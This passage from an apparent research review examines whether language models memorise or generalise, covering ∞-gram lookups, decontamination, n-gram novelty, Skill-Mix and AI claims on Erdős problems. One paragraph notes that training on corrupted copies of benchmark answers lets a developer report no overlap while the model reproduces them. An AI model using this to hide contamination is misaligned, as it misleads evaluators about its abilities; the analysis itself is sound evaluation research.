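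The two figures aren't quite about the same thing. The 90% comes from the Pile index, which is much smaller, and an effective n of 5 requires a match of only four tokens. There are 50,000⁴ possible four-token strings, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, and 360 billion tokens can contain at most 6 in every 100 million of them. The lookup still succeeds nine times out of ten because almost all of the possible strings are gibberish and people write the rest repeatedly. The median effective n was 7, so half the tokens had a match of six tokens or more.

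The number of possible strings is therefore a weak argument that a language model must be generalising, because it is a poor guide to how much real text a lookup covers. Even when a lookup finds a match, its prediction can be wrong. The 5-gram model had a matching context for over 90% of tokens but agreed with only 29% of them.

### Decontamination

All of these results depend on decontamination, the removal of training text that overlaps with the test text. If a test document also appears in the training set, the ∞-gram model matches everything from the document's beginning and copies the rest. Its agreement would approach 100%, but this would show only that the corpus contains copies of test documents.

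Liu and colleagues split each training document into 13-grams and discarded the whole document if at least 80% of them occurred in the evaluation data. This removed about 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million training documents, or 0.6%. Almost three quarters of the removed documents were code from GitHub, where people often copy whole files.

The filter doesn't remove all overlap. It measures the share of the training document that occurs in the test data, so a long anthology that contains an entire test poem will pass, because the poem is a small part of it. A copy with a small change every dozen words will also pass. A stricter filter would lower the 47%, but it might also remove quotations and stock phrases that recur in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed line between this ordinary repetition and the overlap that a filter should remove.

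Overlap is also common enough to matter for tests of language models. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, 2025) searched internet crawls for text from standard benchmarks and found contamination of up to 74.2% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model trained on such a crawl could score highly partly by recall.

### The lookup and the language model on the same tokens

The ∞-gram model's 47% measures its agreement with human-written text, not its similarity to a neural language model. Liu and colleagues also compared it with Llama-2, a family of transformers from Meta with up to 70 billion weights. The two models tend to succeed on the same tokens, but there are many exceptions. Where Llama-2 gives the true token a very low probability, the ∞-gram model still agrees with the text at more than 20% of tokens, and at up to 50% when the ∞-gram prediction is sparse.

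They also mixed the two sets of predictions in a weighted average. With counts from the Pile and a second corpus, RedPajama, the perplexity of the largest Llama-2 model on the Pile's test set fell from 4.65 to 3.95. The gain shows that the lookup adds information about the next token that Llama-2's predictions lack. Meta has not published Llama-2's training data, so the gain may come partly from text the model was not trained on. But the same method lowered the perplexity of GPT-J from 6.51 to 5.85 with counts from the Pile alone, which is GPT-J's own training corpus, so access to different text can't be the whole explanation.

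The gains are smaller on text that is certain to be new. Liu and colleagues took Wikipedia articles written between April and August 2023, after both corpora were complete, and measured how far the mixture closed the gap between Llama-2's perplexity and a perfect score. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it closed between 0% and 6% of the gap, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile's test set. A more elaborate way of setting the mixture's weights closed 3% to 20%. Leftover duplicates would produce such a difference between the test sets, but part of it may arise because they contain different kinds of text. The 47% figure has not been checked on new text in this way.

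Neither the transformer nor the lookup is a good model of the other. If a transformer fails where a lookup in its own training corpus succeeds, it isn't performing that lookup reliably, if at all. Since the lookup misses about half of the tokens in human text, a model that predicts many of those tokens must be using another method for them. The tokens that both predict correctly are weak evidence of a shared method, since many of them are easy.

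Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made a more direct comparison. He took Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, used counts from the Pile, on which they were trained, and tested only contexts that occur in full somewhere in the corpus. The ∞-gram model doesn't have to shorten such contexts, and its counts are then exactly what training pushes the model towards. Suppose a context occurs four times, three times before "red" and once before "blue". The training loss for these four cases is

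−3 log P(red) − log P(blue)

which is lowest when P(red) is 3/4 and P(blue) is 1/4, the same as the shares in the corpus. A model that could give any probabilities to any context, and that minimised its training loss completely, would be a lookup table on every context it had seen.

Real models only sometimes come close to this. Izzo found an almost perfect match, with a total variation distance of 0.0056 or less, on 20% of his sample, and a long tail of contexts with large differences. The match generally improved with model size and training length. He deliberately sampled across different lengths and frequencies, so the 20% is not a share of ordinary text. In a plain random sample, nearly every context would be long and occur only once, and the counts would give a single token a probability of 1.

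Some of the mismatch could be noise from training. To measure this, Izzo compared models of the same size trained on the same corpus in different orders and from different starting weights. The smallest models differed more from one another than from the counts, but the opposite was true for the two larger sizes. Larger models therefore seem to converge on similar predictions that differ from the counts, which is hard to explain if they are lookup tables with random errors. They had particular trouble with frequent contexts that have many possible continuations.

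Each Pythia model is trained on text in windows of 2,048 tokens, and every context it learns from starts at the beginning of a window. Izzo expected the model's best fit to be with counts taken only from such contexts, but it fitted counts from contexts that began one token or 1,024 tokens later almost equally well. It had therefore learned to treat a phrase the same way wherever it fell in the window, a modest kind of generalisation that a table of the training contexts wouldn't have.

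### Counts and performance on tasks

The ∞-gram model is poorly suited to tasks such as answering questions or solving problems, which are what most people have in mind when they ask whether a model generalises. In a trivia question, the clue may be 20 words before the answer, but the longest match usually covers only the last few tokens of the prompt, which may be the same for every question.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore count pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. One of their examples asks for the staple food made from a tropical plant with "a large fleshy root". The pairs include "large fleshy root" with "tapioca" and "grows several feet" with "tapioca". An encoder selects pairs with related meanings, and a search of the corpus counts how often both phrases occur in the same document. The estimated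 probability of the answer phrase is the number of these joint occurrences divided by the number of times the question phrase occurs:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in one document) / count(question phrase)

The two phrases can be any distance apart in the document, so the method can detect connections between phrases too far apart to fit in an n-gram of practical length.

They define distributional memorisation as the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that a language model gives to the same answer phrases. It is high if the model gives more probability to answers that the corpus links more often with the question. They tested Pythia models and the Pile on four benchmarks:

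| Benchmark | Correlation with pair counts | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | above 0.35 | rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need knowledge | above 0.25 | falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mainly need reasoning | weaker for three-word phrases | falls |
| WMT (translation) | not significant | more phrase pairs absent from the corpus |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not significant | rankings differ more from the counts |

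On TriviaQA, the correlation with the ∞-gram model stayed below 0.25, so the pairs account for more of the models' behaviour on that task. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning.

The evidence for generalisation is stronger in translation than in mathematics. Wang and colleagues define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so anything that weakens the correlation counts as generalisation, including mistakes. The Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems. Since nearly all of their answers were wrong, the absence of a correlation can hardly show that they solve mathematics problems by generalising. In translation, larger models produced better translations and also more phrase pairs that occur in no training document, which a model that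 only repeated stored pairs couldn't produce.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the correlation with the ∞-gram model during training, using TriviaQA and Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The correlation rose to a peak, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the correlation had stopped rising. The correlation peaked at about the time the models' internal vectors stopped spreading into more dimensions and began to concentrate in fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that the models first learn statistics of short contexts and later learn to use long ones, though they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

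This need not contradict the finding that trivia answers depend on memorisation, because the two studies use different baselines. In Li and colleagues' data, 72% of the ∞-gram matches were four tokens long or shorter, so their correlation mostly measures how closely a model follows very local patterns. If a model learned late in training to connect "large fleshy root" with "tapioca", it would become more accurate, but its correlation with the ∞-gram model would not change. The improvement would come from recalling facts in the corpus, but a short-context baseline can't distinguish that from generalisation.

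### Frequency is not retrieval

The Pythia models give more probability to TriviaQA answers that are common in their training corpus, the Pile. They may have stored particular passages and retrieved them, or the cause may be that facts that appear often also appear in many different wordings, alongside many related facts, and tend to be easier in general. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' questions asks which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". Roberta Flack's name occurs near these titles in the Pile because many people have written about her, and questions about much-discussed singers are easier for people too.

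In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with more than 410 million weights were generally more accurate on examples whose phrase pairs were more frequent in the training corpus. This was true even for translation, where the correlation between the probabilities was not significant. They point out that more relevant training text could help a model to generalise as well as to memorise.

Two phrases can also occur together in a document that doesn't state the fact in question. For a medical question about a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, the phrase pairs link the vaccine with both the correct answer, "previous seizures", and a wrong option, "allergy to eggs". A document can mention a vaccine and an allergy to say that they are unrelated.

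A weak correlation between a fact's frequency and the probability a model gives it doesn't rule out retrieval, though. A model that reliably recalls every fact it has seen at least ten times will give about the same probability to a fact seen 20 times and one seen 20,000 times. Frequency and probability would hardly correlate among those facts, even though the model retrieved every answer. Exact counts also miss sentences reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a different line break, because these are different token sequences, so *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats such a count as a minimum.

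The clearest test would be to remove the relevant documents, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. With large models, this takes too much computation to repeat for every question. Wang and colleagues instead used saved copies of each model to estimate how much a training step on a given document would have lowered the error on a given test example. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair helped more than documents that contained only the answer phrase. For the largest model, the estimated influence was greatest on TriviaQA. These estimates are better evidence that the documents mattered than a correlation would be, but they are approximate and rest on 50 documents per example. They don't show whether the model stored the sentence or learned something more general from it.

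Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions so that their wording was either more or less common in the training corpus. Across five models, accuracy on TriviaQA was 0.3 to 19 percentage points higher with common wording than with rare wording. On GSM8K, it was 0.1 to 1.6 points higher with rare wording. The researchers take this as support for their division between the two kinds of task. However, the GSM8K differences are small, and a rewritten instruction differs from the original in more than frequency, so a model may follow one phrasing better for other reasons.

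### Which models can be tested

All of these methods need a searchable copy of the model's training corpus. *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the free search service Infini-gram, lists indexes for the Pile (383 billion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion) and the training data that the Allen Institute for AI released with its OLMo 2 model (4.6 trillion). Researchers can also index a corpus themselves, as Michaelov and colleagues did for OpenWebText.

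The largest case so far is OLMo 3. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, indexed the roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data for its 32-billion-weight version. The index takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. They also indexed the 464 billion tokens of training data for Comma, a 7-billion-weight model trained on openly licensed text, and the Danish corpus used to train a successor to Comma.

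Even a full index of a model's main corpus can miss some of its training text. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, the OLMo 2 models finish pretraining on a separate mixture of text that the index of their main corpus doesn't cover. A search can also return a count of zero because the service was down or the query was malformed, so the paper recommends checking that a search finds text known to be in the corpus.

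Most other models' training data cannot be searched, because their developers have not released it. Barmina and colleagues note that this includes most models whose weights are public. Developers of closed models have usually released neither the weights nor the data. Outsiders can still compare such a model's output with a large sample of the web. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers indexes of several snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A match there shows that the text was available online, but not that the developer trained on it. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence that the text was new to the model, because the developer may have used other snapshots, or books and code that were never in the archive.

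## Checking whether generated text and solutions are new

Researchers can also check whether text a model has generated is new by looking up its n-grams in a searchable training corpus. A sequence that doesn't occur in the corpus has verbatim novelty. This is a narrow property, because it depends on the exact tokens and on which corpus the researcher searched.

### Measuring overlap with the corpus

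Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, use two measures. The share of novel n-grams is the proportion of a text's n-grams that are missing from the training corpus. The non-novel suffix length is the length, at each token, of the longest sequence ending there that does occur in the corpus. Their example treats each letter as a token. The corpus consists of two documents, "hello" and "world", and the generated text is "lloyd":

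| Letter | l | l | o | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence ending there that is in the corpus | l | ll | llo | none | d |
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four pairs of letters (oy and yd) are new, as are two of the three triples and both four-letter sequences. The suffix lengths average 1.4.

The share of novel n-grams almost always rises with n, because any sequence that contains a new pair is also new. The average suffix length summarises this curve in one number, but a few long copies can dominate it. If a model copies a 1,000-token document in full, the suffix lengths run from 1 to 1,000 and average about 500.

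Merrill and colleagues built a search tool, Rusty-DAWG, for these measurements. It stores the corpus as a network and follows links as it reads each token of the query, so a search takes no longer in a large corpus than in a small one. But it needs 29 bytes of memory per corpus token, compared with seven for a suffix array.

### Comparing models with human writers

Both measures are hard to interpret without a comparison, so researchers also apply them to human text of a similar kind. Most word pairs in any new document already occur in a large corpus, while a sequence of 50 tokens will nearly always be new unless someone copied it. If the model's text has fewer novel n-grams than the human text, the model is repeating its training text more than new human text normally does.

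In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) used an early set of tests called RAVEN to compare the novelty of model-generated and human text. Three of the models were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Each model continued 1,000 prompts from the collection's test set, and the human baseline was the text that followed each prompt in the original articles. The models produced fewer new word pairs and triples than the human writers, but for sequences longer than six words, their text was more novel than the human text. However, GPT-2, a larger model they also tested, sometimes reproduced training passages of over 1,000 words.

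Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with the eight Pythia models and the Pile. Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. The obvious human baseline was the Pile's own validation set, but 2.4% of the sampled documents in it matched training text in full, and 25% shared a 50-token sequence with the training set. They therefore relied on Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date. Their main results, for the model with 12 billion weights, contradict RAVEN's:

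| Study | Sequence | New in model text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues (WikiText-103) | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| McCoy and colleagues (WikiText-103) | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues (the Pile) | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Merrill and colleagues (the Pile) | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Merrill and colleagues (the Pile) | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia's text is slightly more novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this may differ from RAVEN's results because their models and corpus are larger. Their other results point to two more causes.

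McCoy and colleagues sampled only from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, whereas the Pythia figures in the table come from sampling the full distribution. When Merrill and colleagues narrowed the choice, Pythia's text became less novel than the recent human text at short lengths too, as in RAVEN. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, cut the share of novel 10-grams from 93% to 71%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, produced almost nothing new with eight candidates, even at 100 tokens. However, the beam search result comes from a single document, because a model with no prompt and no random choices writes the same text every time.

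The human baselines also differ. RAVEN's comes from the same collection as the training text. At every length, Pythia's text is more novel than the equivalent baseline, the Pile's validation set. This agrees with RAVEN's result for long sequences. WikiText-103 also has plenty of repetition, including 159 formulaic articles about different years of The Boat Race, a rowing competition. Changing the sampling method is therefore enough to reproduce half of RAVEN's pattern, and changing the baseline reproduces the other half. Corpus size may still matter, but neither study varied it alone.

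Among the Pythia models, larger ones generally wrote less novel text. The average non-novel suffix length was 4.18 tokens for the model with 70 million weights and 6.19 for the one with 12 billion, compared with 4.74 for the recent human text. By this measure, the three smallest models wrote more novel text than the human sample.

A language model can produce new text without writing well. Merrill and colleagues point out that the word "n-gram" repeated four times is novel because it doesn't appear in the large corpus they checked. McCoy and colleagues found that every change in sampling that increased novelty also reduced text quality, which they estimated from another model's perplexity.

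Genre may also explain part of the gap between the largest Pythia model and human writers. Many of the sequences the model copied were software licences and boilerplate code. One 64-token stretch of the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. A model trained on the Pile will sometimes write code, and human programmers also begin their code with a copied licence, but the human baseline consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers. A baseline that included new code would probably have contained more long matches.

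### Paraphrases and near copies

Exact matching counts a paraphrase as new, even if all its content comes from a training document. Merrill and colleagues therefore treat verbatim novelty as an upper bound on novelty of meaning.

A model can also reproduce a passage word for word when its training corpus contained no exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

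The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, or some 60,000. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for close variants of a random selection of these, and found one for every sequence they checked. Variants that differed by even one token had not been deleted. A search for exact 50-token matches would have classed all 60,000 completions as new, although the model probably reconstructed many of them from close variants in its training data.

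A stricter filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target. The model trained on this version completed about 1% of the targets, and most of those followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues report no "creative generalization", meaning a completion that neither neighbouring text nor a recognisable pattern explained. However, their models had at most 2.8 billion weights, and the test was unlikely to detect much creativity because it only checks whether a model reproduces a passage that somebody else wrote.

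They also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and briefly trained existing models on the copies. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of each copy. Even a model with half a billion weights then reproduced the original exactly, because different copies had lost different tokens. A developer could use the same method to train a model on benchmark answers and still report no overlap.

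The retraining experiment also weakens the opposite inference, that a generated sequence found in the corpus was copied from it. The first model's corpus contained all 151,598 passages, so each completion looked like recall, but for about 40% of them a model trained without the exact passage gave the same completion. A match therefore doesn't show that the model needed that copy, and for a sequence such as a run of Roman numerals it may not have needed any copy. Licences are again common among the passages completed without the exact copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with an OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

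### Novel wording and creative wording

Some researchers have used n-gram novelty to measure creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the judgements of 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two OLMo models had written from summaries of those passages. They rated short expressions, which counted as creative only if they made sense both alone and in context and seemed original. This study and a smaller follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 ratings in total.

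The researchers scored the n-gram novelty of each expression by its perplexity under an ∞-gram model of the OLMo training corpus. An expression scores high if its words rarely or never follow one another in the corpus. The odds that a writer judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard-deviation increase in this score. Even so, in about 91% of ratings in the most novel quarter, writers did not judge the expression creative.

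The 91% is less damaging to the measure than it sounds, because creative expressions are rare in any text. The writers judged only about 7% of the expressions they saw to be original. A good measure could therefore select a group with far more creative expressions than average, even if most of the group is not creative.

The creative expressions that n-gram novelty misses are better evidence against it. A quarter of all expressions that a writer judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", a line of very common words that a writer praised for showing emotional distance. GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but a writer found that it didn't make sense in context. In the OLMo models' text, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit the context. The human text showed no such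 relationship. A model's unusual word sequences are thus more likely than an author's to be mistakes, so a score that rewards both equally will overstate the model's creativity.

### Combining skills at random

Verbatim novelty is also a poor test of novel composition, which requires a correct combination of known parts. It can count a paraphrase as new even if the paraphrase combines nothing, and it can miss a new idea expressed in familiar phrases. RAVEN also compared grammatical structures. In 74% of the sentences generated by one of its models, the overall structure matched no sentence in the training set, though a sentence with a new structure can still be nonsense.

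Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, instead ask for a combination of skills that the model is unlikely to have seen. They pick k skills at random from a list of N and ask the model to write a text that uses all of them, for example a metaphor, a logical fallacy and an appeal to authority. They argue from "simple probability calculations" that GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills suggests that it combined skills in ways not found in its training text.

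Some invented numbers show how such an argument works. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 possible pairs but about 75 million sets of five. Suppose that the training corpus has 10 billion short passages, and that each skill occurs in one passage in a thousand, independently of the others. All five skills in a given set then occur together in one passage in 10¹⁵, so the expected number in the whole corpus is

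10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁵

Only about 750 of the 75 million sets would occur anywhere in the training text, so a model that could only reuse combinations from that text would fail on almost every random set. A success rate of even 10% would be strong evidence that the model can also produce new combinations.

The argument works because the skills are rare. The large number of combinations isn't enough by itself, since in this example there are fewer sets of skills than passages. If each skill occurred in one passage in a hundred, a typical set of five would occur once on average, and about 63% of sets would occur at least once. A model could then succeed on most prompts by imitating a passage that already had the right combination. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of how often people use each skill, which is much harder to obtain than a count of tokens.

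The argument also assumes that skills occur independently, which is doubtful. Irony and metaphor, for example, probably occur together in literary prose more often than chance would predict. Such correlations make some sets of skills more common and others rarer, which doesn't defeat the argument as long as most sets remain absent. But a few successes on sets of related skills are weak evidence. The grader must also be reliable, since a lenient one could give credit for a metaphor that isn't there.

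Even if a combination of skills is new, the model may have done little to combine them. It could write a separate stock sentence for each skill, unless a length limit rules this out. It could also adapt a training passage that already used four of the five skills.

Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for language models from a 2021 paper. They assume that a stochastic parrot can't produce combinations that were absent from training. But McCoy and colleagues describe a stochastic parrot as a system that memorises examples and recombines them in shallow ways, and such a system would be expected to produce new combinations. The counting argument can rule out a lookup of complete examples, but it can't measure how shallow the recombination was.

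### Solutions that were already published

Mathematical problems avoid some of these difficulties, because a proof is either correct or not and specialists often know which questions are unanswered. But people can still be mistaken about what is already known. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website.

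Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found references that already contained solutions to the problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Another mathematician, Mark Sellke, had earlier described the problems more carefully as "listed as open".

In a column, Olson accuses the model of presenting answers from the internet as its own. Bloom's correction doesn't support that accusation. Bloom described a successful literature search, and Weil called the results new solutions. Finding overlooked papers is useful, but it is retrieval. A mathematician who judged GPT-5 by how many problems it removed from the open list would have mistaken retrieval for proof.

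### A test on 68 open problems

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test designed to avoid this mistake (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 from a list with 652 unsolved problems. He looked for difficult problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for the obscure problems on his site.

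A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

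One of Astra's two results, on problem 126, concerns how many primes divide the sums formed by adding any two different numbers from a set of n positive whole numbers. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as log n, up to a constant factor, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a set of a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

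The other result, on problem 74, concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was extremely close to bipartite. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the finite parts are close enough to bipartite.

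Adamczewski and Bloom ran further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including these, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. They report the two figures separately because the extra attempts varied from problem to problem. Astra had disproved a third conjecture during the main run, but they excluded the result because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

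The failures are weaker evidence about the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, for an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had resolved, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October 2026, the number of problems solved by people and AI systems had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines that release. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it claimed results on 372 of them, with full solutions to 63% of those. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed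 that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can repeat them.

### What an open problem rules out

If a problem really was open when a model's training data ended, the model can't have copied a complete solution from that data. The latest published cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested by the end of October 2026 was June 2026, before any known solution to the 68 problems. This is better evidence of novelty than a failed corpus search, because a search can miss a paraphrase, and specialists knew of no solution in any wording. The remaining risk is that a solution was published and forgotten, as in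 the GPT-5 episode.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the solution to an open problem, even a famous one, may be just a small change to a known proof, one that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of cases, from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in ways that can count as legitimate research.

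Astra's proof of problem 548, from the additional attempts, shows why a solution can be hard to place in this range. The conjecture, which dates from 1962, concerns trees, which are connected graphs without loops. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. The proof considers all orderings of the n points and counts, across all of them, how often a line joins the first point to a later one. If the graph has m lines, the total is exactly 2m(n − 1)!. Astra also showed that if some tree with k points is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Together these give

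2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! leaves m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique that will have appeared many times in any model's training data. Nobody had published this choice of what to count together with the argument for the upper limit, so the proof qualifies as a novel composition. The Lean checker can't determine whether the proof contains a significant new idea.

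Getting different proofs from repeated attempts is some evidence that a model is not reproducing a single stored argument. Astra proved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom judge that these contain three distinct proofs. The six disproofs of problem 74 also seem to use three different arguments, but the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Adamczewski and Bloom say these judgements come from a superficial first look. A model could also produce several proofs by adapting several known ones.

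The four models that solved nothing are a rough control. They had the same tools and the same collection of papers, so access to the literature wasn't enough to solve the problems within the budget. But they also differ from Astra in training data and general ability, so their failure doesn't show how much Astra relied on existing proofs. A closer equivalent of the retrieval baselines used for text would find the published argument most similar to each solution and measure how much the model had to change. For now, that comparison depends on mathematicians reading the proofs. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and he and Adamczewski expect it to take some time to work out how it relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

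## Models trained on sequences whose source is known

The true probability of each next word in ordinary English is unknown, so when a model's predictions match those from n-gram counts, it is hard to tell whether counting was the right method or a shortcut. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences generated from known probabilities. They can then compare a model's predictions with the true probabilities, with simpler rules and, for some sources, with the best possible prediction from the prompt. They also know exactly what the model saw in training, so they can test it on a source that was not in the training data.

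### When counting is the correct solution

The simplest of these sources is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. A chain with three possible tokens, A, B and C, has a table of nine probabilities. The row for A gives the probabilities that A, B or C follows an A.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers on sequences from such chains, mostly with two or three different tokens. They drew a new table at random for every training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely. The same table almost never appears twice, so memorising tables doesn't help, and anything the model gets right about a particular chain must come from the prompt.

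The best possible predictor averages over all the tables that could have produced the prompt and gives more weight to those that fit it better. For these chains, the average reduces to a bigram count with add-one smoothing. If i is the current token, j a candidate for the next and k the number of different tokens, then

P(j | i) = (count(i followed by j) + 1) / (count(i followed by any token) + k)

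In the prompt A B A C A B A, B follows A twice and C follows A once. Adding one to each count gives 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The unsmoothed bigram gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three observations are too few to conclude that A never follows A, and a predictor that gave A zero probability would have infinite training loss if A came next.

The total variation distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed answers is 1/6 here. With 200 Bs and 100 Cs after A, it would be about 0.003. Only short prompts, or tokens that are rare in the prompt, can therefore separate a model that smooths its counts from one that doesn't. (The smoothed bigram itself falls very slightly short of the best possible predictor, because it ignores what the first token reveals about the chain. The difference disappears as the prompt grows.)

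Edelman and colleagues' models came close to the best possible loss, and their attention patterns matched the induction circuit. A one-layer transformer never reached this solution.

In this experiment, agreement with an in-context bigram is good evidence of in-context learning, even in the strict sense of learning a link between input and output from the prompt. The model learned the counting procedure in training, but it can only have got the probabilities from the prompt. No better method exists for predicting these sequences. On ordinary text the same agreement would be less impressive, because a bigram is a poor model of English.

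### Why training stalls on simpler counts

The models learned to count pairs in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. Their loss then fell quickly to the level of the in-context unigram, stayed almost flat for a long time and fell again to the level of the bigram. Edelman and colleagues confirmed this order by comparing the models' predictions with those of each rule. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three attention heads per layer went through a further stage and ended close to the trigram solution, while models with one head per layer got no further than bigrams.

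Michaelov and colleagues found the same order for corpus n-grams in language models. The result fits their suggestion that next-token prediction may itself produce the stages, since these sequences have no grammar or meaning. But the comparison is only an analogy, because the models trained on these sequences had to learn procedures for counting tokens in each new prompt rather than store frequencies in their weights.

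The unigram stage may delay learning of the bigram solution rather than help it. Edelman and colleagues changed the source so that all tokens were equally common in the long run, which makes unigram prediction no better than a blind guess. Models trained on these chains learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with one component that looks back and another that matches tokens. The first component gets a useful training signal only once the matching component is partly right. The analysis predicts that as the model learns to look one token back, it also starts to look three and five tokens back, although this doesn't help. They found the same pattern in the first layer of their transformers shortly before the induction circuit formed. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the simplified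 model probably captures part of how the real ones learn.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer a more general explanation of the plateaus. Training changes each weight to reduce the average error, by an amount that depends on how steeply the error falls (the gradient). They proved that a model that computes a shorter n-gram than the source requires is at a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero, so training barely changes the weights.

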